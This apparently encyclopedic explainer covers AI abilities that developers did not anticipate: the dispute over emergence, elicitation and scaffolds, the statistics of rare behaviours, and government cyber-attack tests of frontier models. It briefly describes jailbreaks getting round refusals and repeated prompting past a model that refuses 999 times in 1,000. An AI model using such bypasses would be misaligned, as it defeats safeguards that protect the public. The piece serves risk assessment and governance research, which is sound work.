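# Unanticipated abilities in deployed AI systems: benefits, harms and how to govern them

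## What it means for an ability to be unanticipated

An unanticipated ability is something an AI system can do that its developer did not aim for, did not forecast, or did not detect before release. Such abilities appear mostly in general-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, which handle many kinds of task. Some help people, some endanger them, and many can do either. Companies release these systems, and governments write rules for them, without knowing everything the systems can do.

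An ability (technical papers usually say "capability") is something a system can do given suitable prompts, tools and computing time, whether or not it tends to do it. A model may fail at a problem when a user asks once in plain words, then solve it when the user rewords the question, connects a calculator or pays for more computing time. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore applies only to a particular set-up.

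### Discovered, not designed

Programmers write a conventional program line by line, and somebody can usually say which line produces which behaviour. Developers instead train a language model on text, without typing in facts such as that apples grow on trees. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the starting point as a mathematical function whose parameters are randomly chosen numbers. A training algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a stretch of text with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over an immense quantity of text.

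Training a model to predict the next word, a seemingly narrow objective, can give it a range of skills. Text from the internet contains sums, translations and program code, and a model that continues all of these well has picked up some skill at each. The developer chose the objective and the data, but has to test the trained model to learn which skills it acquired and how good they are. This is the reason for the saying, which CSET repeats, that a model's abilities are "discovered, not designed".

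*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the order in which developers build and release a system. Pre-training, the stage just described, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good work or by rewarding the outputs they want, and they alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the scores. Then they add filters, tools and an interface, release the system, and continue to adjust it.

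Developers target some abilities in post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and techniques of this kind account for a growing share of recent progress. But developers specify only the reward, and the training process determines the method the model learns. Also, nobody can test for an ability until it exists and someone has thought to look for it.

### Three senses of the word

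An ability may be unanticipated because the developer never aimed for it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) tested whether general language models could predict if people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend within two years, a task they thought such models should not be used for. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a program built for the purpose. With race in the prompt, the model was also biased, wrongly predicting reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

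Developers wanted some other abilities, but these appeared earlier than forecast. In a 2021 forecasting competition, researchers badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022. CSET reports that their predictions the next year were much closer.

In the last sense, an ability is unanticipated because the developers' tests missed it. For example, some time after language models came into use, users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. The ability had been in the released models all along.

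These senses overlap, but an ability can be unanticipated in one sense and not in another. During 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. None of the companies had aimed for that ability, but all of them had foreseen it and tested for it, so it did not take them by surprise. The distinction affects what to ask of a developer, because better forecasting does not help if testers then fail to elicit the ability.

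### Abilities, tendencies and effects on society

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity to do it. A model may have all the skills needed to deceive people but rarely use them. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the propensity but can leave the ability intact. Users who find a way around the refusal, called a "jailbreak", can then use that ability.

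Abilities and tendencies also need to be measured differently. In a standard model of test scores, the chance of success at a task is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. More ability never lowers the chance, but too much or too little of a tendency such as risk aversion can spoil an answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore replaces the rising curve with a window that has a lower and an upper limit. Removing the upper limit gives the ordinary ability curve again.

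An ability that everybody foresaw can still have unforeseen effects on society. If a model can write advertising copy, for example, whether copywriters lose work depends on employers, prices and the law. No amount of testing the model alone would reveal such effects, so Shevlane and colleagues leave these "structural" risks out of their testing programme. Bengio and colleagues treat them separately, as systemic risks.

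### Helpful and harmful uses of one skill

Whether an ability is beneficial or harmful depends mostly on how it is used, by whom and in what circumstances. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, make this point in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. They observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To be certain that a model would never write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Similarly, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to secure it.

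Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, mainly sexual imagery of children, which is wrong however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model. Both sides agree that context matters, but they differ over how often a developer can act sensibly without knowing the context.

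Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to make "mostly harmful" more exact. Their value ratio divides the total harm from misuses of a system by the total value of its legitimate uses:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

Suppose an ability has a million legitimate uses worth $10 each and ten misuses that each do $100,000 of damage. The harm totals $1 million and the value $10 million, so the ratio of harm to value is 0.1. If we also consider the absolute size of each total, abilities fall into four classes.

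| Class | Harm and value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly beneficial | Value large, harm small | Answering questions in Farsi, which some models became able to do quite suddenly as developers enlarged them |
| Mainly harmful | Harm exceeds value | Turning a photograph of a clothed person into a nude |
| Double-edged (often called dual-use) | Both large, through the same skill | Finding security flaws in software |
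| Of no consequence | Both close to nothing | Replying to the odd string "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a definition of "distribute" |

The last example is more a quirk than an ability, but ChatGPT users discovered it the same way they discover useful abilities. An ability's class can also change. The ability to find software flaws does less damage once defenders have patched them, and a quirk may turn out to give attackers a way in.

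Even the clearest cases depend on a judgement about whether the harmful uses outweigh the beneficial ones. Anderljung and Hazell say it would be better not to have DeepNude, an application built to undress people in photographs. The Normal Tech essay at first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to its rule, but a later correction withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. The correction still describes refusing to generate any nudes as worthwhile, because society loses much less than it would if models refused to write emails.

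The ratio of benefit to harm can mislead when the possible harm is extreme. A drug discovery program may do far more good than harm, but it can also propose new poisons. Anderljung and Hazell hold that a harm severe enough in absolute terms deserves heavy spending on prevention, even when the benefits outweigh it.

### Where the policy debate began

Ganguli and colleagues, all then at the AI company Anthropic, started the debate by describing a paradox. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do at a given size. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored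 80%. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on any single day.

They also argue that companies have strong reasons to build and release models whose particular abilities they do not know. Average performance improves so reliably as models grow that a company can estimate what a larger model will cost and expect a return, which makes the investment much less of a gamble. Scientific interest and prestige add to the incentive. Researchers still dispute how sudden the jumps in ability are, but the argument does not depend on them. Users can type anything into a language model, and that alone means many abilities will stay hidden until somebody happens on the right input.

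The following year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used this to argue for legislation. Its contributors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies with a stake in the outcome. "Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, but the paper uses the term only for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It names three difficulties in regulating them. The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The "deployment safety problem" is that it is hard to keep a released model from causing harm, and the "proliferation problem" is that models spread quickly.

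These problems make one another worse. A developer cannot build a specific safeguard against an ability it does not know about, and a model may be copied or stolen before anyone learns that it needed guarding. Much regulation at the time applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues object that an unknown ability may affect people outside all of those settings. They propose safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. They also warn that such rules could stifle innovation. A later textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA uses the same phrase, presenting the unexpected capabilities problem as one of three fundamental problems of AI governance.

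### The problem for rule-makers

A rule strict enough to stop every unknown harm would also stop the unknown benefits. To judge a restriction, Anderljung and Hazell multiply the value ratio by the targetedness ratio, which is roughly the share of harm the restriction removes divided by the share of legitimate value it removes. A filter that prevents 90% of the harm and removes 3% of the legitimate value has a targetedness ratio of 30. If the total harm is a tenth of the total legitimate value, the value ratio is 0.1 and the product is 3, meaning the filter removes three times as much harm as value.

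Nobody can build such a filter for an undiscovered ability. A general ban removes harm and value in equal proportion, so its targetedness is 1. At the same value ratio of 0.1, it removes ten times as much value as harm. If the ratio were 10, the ban would be well worth imposing because it would remove ten times as much harm as value, but the ratio for an undiscovered ability is unknown.

Testers cannot list all of a model's abilities before it is released. They can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to perform a task, but failed attempts don't prove that the ability is absent. Users then find abilities that the testers missed. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares testers to children on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

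Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. One way to gather evidence is learning by doing, which means using a technology more widely to find out its effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some abilities come to light only after a million people have the model. The other way is learning by waiting, which means allowing time for research before wider use and forgoing whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. How much wider use one can risk depends on irreversibility, or how hard it is to undo a release once harm appears. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies of open weights, which are parameters that anyone may download. Weights can also spread without the developer's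 consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

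## Why abilities go unnoticed until after release

Before releasing a model, a developer can learn what it will be able to do by extrapolating from smaller models or by testing the model itself. Extrapolation misses abilities that appear abruptly or that nobody has thought to measure. Users may also find abilities that testing missed, because they later have better tools, more computing time or more attempts than the testers had.

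### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) discusses dozens of abilities, including GPT-3's arithmetic, that smaller models lack and larger models have. It calls these abilities emergent. As models get larger, their test scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise sharply. Google's LaMDA models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 68 billion parameters. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted another score near zero.

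Another case is Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, by enlarging it to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had not foreseen that greater scale would be enough.

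Model size does not reliably predict new abilities either. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did about as well as chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. Wei and colleagues think that better training data and design differences may explain this, though they know of no study that separates the possible causes. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model lacks an ability because larger models lacked it.

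### Jumps that come from the scoring

Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers mark the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, that each token has probability p of being right, and that the examiner gives credit only if every token is right. Then:

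chance of success ≈ p^L

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent of one another. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is untrue, but the formula's curves look much like the published ones. For a ten-token answer it gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
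| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

The average number of mistakes falls gradually as the model improves, but an examiner who gives credit only for fully correct answers sees scores stay near zero until p passes 0.70 and then climb steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.50, the model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

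Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they took the same answers and counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

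Schaeffer and colleagues examined other researchers' claims about BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump in ability by changing how they scored image-processing networks. Larger networks were gradually better at reconstructing pictures, but the skill seemed to appear all at once when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a fixed cutoff.

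The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that small models scored no better than chance but gave the right answers more probability as model size increased. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps, partly because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which do not require a long answer to be perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice answers are also marked all or nothing. They argue that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded in a university news article, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

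Later studies have found cases of both kinds. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compares 19 models on multi-step problems. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored almost nothing, and scores rose abruptly above that level. The last step in one group of problems was simple division, which researchers do not usually count as an emergent ability. The study therefore suggests that the jump came from small errors accumulating over the steps, much as in the formula above.

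By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remain when the scoring changes. The researchers gave two multiple-choice exams to models at various stages of training. They scored the exams with the usual measure and with smooth ones, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Under every measure, scores began to improve only after the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

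There is also a theoretical argument that some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. A shallower network lacks the ability however it is scored. This is strong evidence that real thresholds can exist, but it concerns one artificial task and leaves open how many practically important abilities have one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and uses continuous measures inside the models instead, but still reports discontinuities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

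### Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

This dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding whether to release a model. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the larger models existed, for tasks on which others had already reported a jump. A forecaster would have to choose the task and the measure beforehand, then predict the size at which a model becomes good enough to matter. Wei and colleagues had a smooth measure for their six tasks, but it did not enable them to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

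Even an accurate forecast of the smooth quantity can be a poor forecast of the ability. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get 95% of tokens right, give or take three percentage points. By the formula above, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is between 43% and 82%. For a hundred-token answer, the range is proportionally much wider, from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 8, because the uncertainty about each token compounds over the length of the answer.

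All-or-nothing scores also often matter most. A program that exploits a security flaw either works or fails, so an attacker gains little from one that is nine-tenths correct. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about. They recommend smooth measures for forecasting, or much larger tests when an all-or-nothing score is necessary.

### Abilities added after training

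Forecasts based on a model's size and training also leave out improvements that come from what people do with the model afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They argue that these gains are becoming more important because enlarging the initial training run accounts for less of overall progress than it once did.

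An inference gain comes from giving a model more computing time while it works on an answer. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A developer that tests its model with a modest amount of computing time may therefore miss abilities that appear when a user gives it more.

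A systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Outsiders build such systems too. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues point out that the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once people know it, even if the underlying model stays on its owner's computers.

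An asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise in nuclear physics, or specialised equipment. The evidence for these gains is thinner. Goemans and colleagues offer hypothetical examples and concede that the gains are very hard to estimate because the assets are secret. Few people hold such assets, but the developer cannot test for what those people might achieve with the model.

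Goemans and colleagues use the term "elicitation failure" for cases where a developer fails to bring out abilities that others later bring out. They doubt that testers can find the absolute limit of what a model can do, since each new scaffold may raise it. Developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. That question is easier to answer, but the answer goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and techniques spread.

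One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and other prominent demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so testing the model itself may catch most of what matters. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability with the help of additions. The objection is also little reassurance to a company releasing a frontier model, because if complex scaffolds work best on the strongest models, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, the newest model has the most abilities left to discover.

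### How large the additions can be

An earlier attempt to measure such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the addition. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the addition as a plain model trained with computation C′, then:

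compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, researchers had trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. Some of their other estimates were as follows:

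| Addition | Gain on selected tests | One-off cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Same |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Running it as an agent that divides up work and learns from mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
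| Producing 100 solutions and having a second model choose the best | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These additions were cheap compared with training. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One-tenth of a percent of that is $50,000, which a small company could afford. They concluded that many more people can extend a frontier model's abilities than can build such a model, perhaps in ways nobody anticipated. They also suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by putting protections in place before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous, to allow for later improvements.

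The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, because they relied on other researchers' results, which were reported in different ways. A gain on one kind of test may not carry over to others, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation. The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier. Many of the additions have since become standard, so testers now routinely include them, and the surprises come from newer additions.

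In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attack two simulated networks, one of which required 32 steps to take over. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. A tester who stops at a given budget may therefore miss abilities that would appear with a larger one. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, also concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

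The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit on computing changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. AISI used seven sets of tests, and success rates rose by up to 25 percent with more computing time, according to The Decoder's news report *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Newer models benefited most from higher limits, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models and makes the improvement from old to new look smaller than it is.

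Sometimes a low score reflects a fault in the test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (AISI, 2025) examined 6,390 records of models working on AISI's tests and found cases in which the model had refused the task or its tools had malfunctioned. A pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases from a lack of skill, even though a user with a jailbreak or a working tool might have succeeded.

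### What a clean test can rule out

Testers with excellent tools still try only a small sample of what users will ask. If an ability shows up in a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent prompts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An ability that shows up once in a million prompts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts. If the public then sends the model 100 million prompts a day, the ability will show up about 100 times a day. Testers would have needed about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it before release.

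We can also use the formula to find the highest plausible value of p after n tests reveal nothing. We take this to be the value at which all n tests would miss the ability 5% of the time, and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians use this as a 95% upper bound on the frequency of any event that never happens in n trials, and call it the "rule of three."

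If an ability never appears in 10,000 random test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it could appear 30,000 times a day in a system that receives 100 million prompts daily. This would not matter if the ability were writing slightly better poems, but even a handful of occurrences could be too many if it were helping with a weapon. Testers cannot run enough random prompts to rule out an ability that rare.

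The rule of three holds only if the test prompts resemble the prompts users will send, and often they do not. Users may write in languages the testers do not know, or connect the model to software that did not exist during testing. An ability that depends on a scaffold the testers lack will never appear in their tests, no matter how many prompts they try. The rule also depends on testers recognising an ability when they see it, which is doubtful if they were not looking for it.

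How often an ability appears can also change after release. Once someone publishes a prompt that elicits it, others can use that prompt deliberately. An ability that appeared by chance in one prompt in a million may then appear whenever someone wants it to.

Testers can improve their odds of finding an ability by searching for it instead of sampling at random. For example, a specialist who suspects a model can find software flaws will give it code to examine. Some testers also use programs to search for prompts that produce a particular behaviour. But such a search can turn up behaviours too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it covers the wrong kinds of prompt.

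### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers may be able to estimate the risk of some rare behaviours before they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that doesn't produce a behaviour on one attempt may still produce it once in a thousand attempts. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its Claude models.

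The researchers estimated the probability that each prompt in a small test would make the model produce the unwanted output. A result from the statistics of extreme values implies that −log(−log q) should rise roughly linearly with log n, where q is the highest probability expected among n prompts. They fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

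In one experiment, researchers tried to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any of 90,000 prompts would produce the instructions, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives the developer a false sense of security.

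They also calculated the chance that at least one of many prompts would succeed, using the detection formula with a different probability for each prompt. This chance can be high even when each prompt nearly always fails. Someone who keeps trying will therefore eventually get past a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that found nothing. But the method works only for behaviours that researchers have already named and can recognise. It can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but it cannot reveal a kind of danger nobody has listed. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, though they acknowledged that attackers adapt. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the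 billions they say deployed models handle each day.

### Forecasting particular skills

Predicting how well a larger model will do at a particular task has proved difficult even for familiar tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study. In the best case, performance on a task follows a simple curve:

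y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here x measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, y is its performance on the task, and researchers estimate a, b and c from smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed a curve of this form. On the others, as models got better at predicting text, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

Small choices by the researchers could also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured x on computer code instead of web text, the other of two training datasets looked better for one task. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three showed different trends in each. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answers to choose from.

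The 39% is not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Many of the irregular tasks were merely noisy or flat, and sudden jumps were only one of five kinds of irregularity. The data came from two research projects, and the models taken from one of them had at most a billion parameters. In one case, a trend was missing because the models were too similar to one another. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties. Until then, they advise researchers to check that a trend holds for their own task and set-up before relying on it.

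How well a gain can be forecast also depends on its source. Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising to forecast, because performance often rises regularly with computing time. They think gains from new scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and gains from restricted assets harder still, because researchers cannot even establish the present level.

### Forecasting the speed of progress

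Forecasters can follow a broad measure across many models instead of predicting one skill at a time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses the length of task that a model can complete on its own. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of a set of cybersecurity tasks and used expert estimates of how long the rest would take. It calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

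In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. If a horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H × 2^(t/d)

A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the November rate, and to about 94 minutes at the February rate. After two years, it would be about 2 hours at the November rate and 9 hours at the February rate. The revision shortened the time defenders could expect to have, although AISI had used the same general method throughout.

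Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI later described their gains, in April 2026, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. In May, it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It had also warned that its curve summarized past results and was not a prediction.

The faster estimate did not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Separate results on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. It is therefore fairly safe to say that progress was fast and the eight-month figure was too long. The size of the latest jump is much less certain, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or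 more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. When AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

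## Which unforeseen abilities have helped, harmed or done both

OpenAI built GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict text in general. Early users found that it could turn a plain description of a web page or a simple function into code. A year later, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the company had not explicitly trained it to do this. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short programming problems in their test, but its limited ability was promising enough for OpenAI to train a descendant, Codex, on public code. Codex solved 29% of the problems at the first attempt, and a version of it became GitHub Copilot, which completes code as programmers type.

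Writing code, a skill the developer had not aimed for, became a product within about a year. Chen and colleagues warned that Codex could suggest insecure code and that beginners might trust it too much. AI companies have since worked hard to improve their models' programming, and the same skill may also help a model find ways to break programs.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an outsider could abuse. It was also unusually good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as taking over a computer. An attacker needs both skills, whereas a defender mainly needs to find and repair vulnerabilities,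 though a working exploit is good proof that a vulnerability is real.

Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It adds that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. In one internal test, Anthropic ran its models on roughly 7,000 entry points into software projects and graded the damage on five levels. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the third level once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

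"Unanticipated" only partly fits this case. We have only Anthropic's word that it did not train the model to write exploits, and exploit writing is a programming task, so a company that trains a model heavily on programming should expect some of this ability. Anthropic and outside testers were also looking for cyber skills, and found them before the public had the model. The main surprise was the size of the jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from around the same time, was two or three months ahead.

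### The British government's tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a target system and bring back a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these tasks from beginner to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

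Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated networks, or "cyber ranges". One of these is The Last Ones, the 32-step company network from its study of computing budgets, which AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant. However, it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

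The formula for long answers, p^L, also applies roughly to a range, with p as the chance of completing each step and L as the number of steps, here 32, instead of the number of tokens. A model that finishes three times in ten has a p of about 0.963, and raising p to 0.98 would increase its chance of finishing to 52%. A model may therefore need to improve only a little before it starts completing whole attacks.

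AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos. Within weeks it tested a later version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this was a first for any model. Ten attempts is too few to rule out luck. If the early version had also made ten attempts and failed them all, and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would go to the later version by chance about one time in ten. But other tests also suggest that the later version was more capable. According to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some people who called Mythos overhyped were therefore right about the version whose results they had seen, but that version was not the one in use.

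AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. Because AISI's ranges have no human defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

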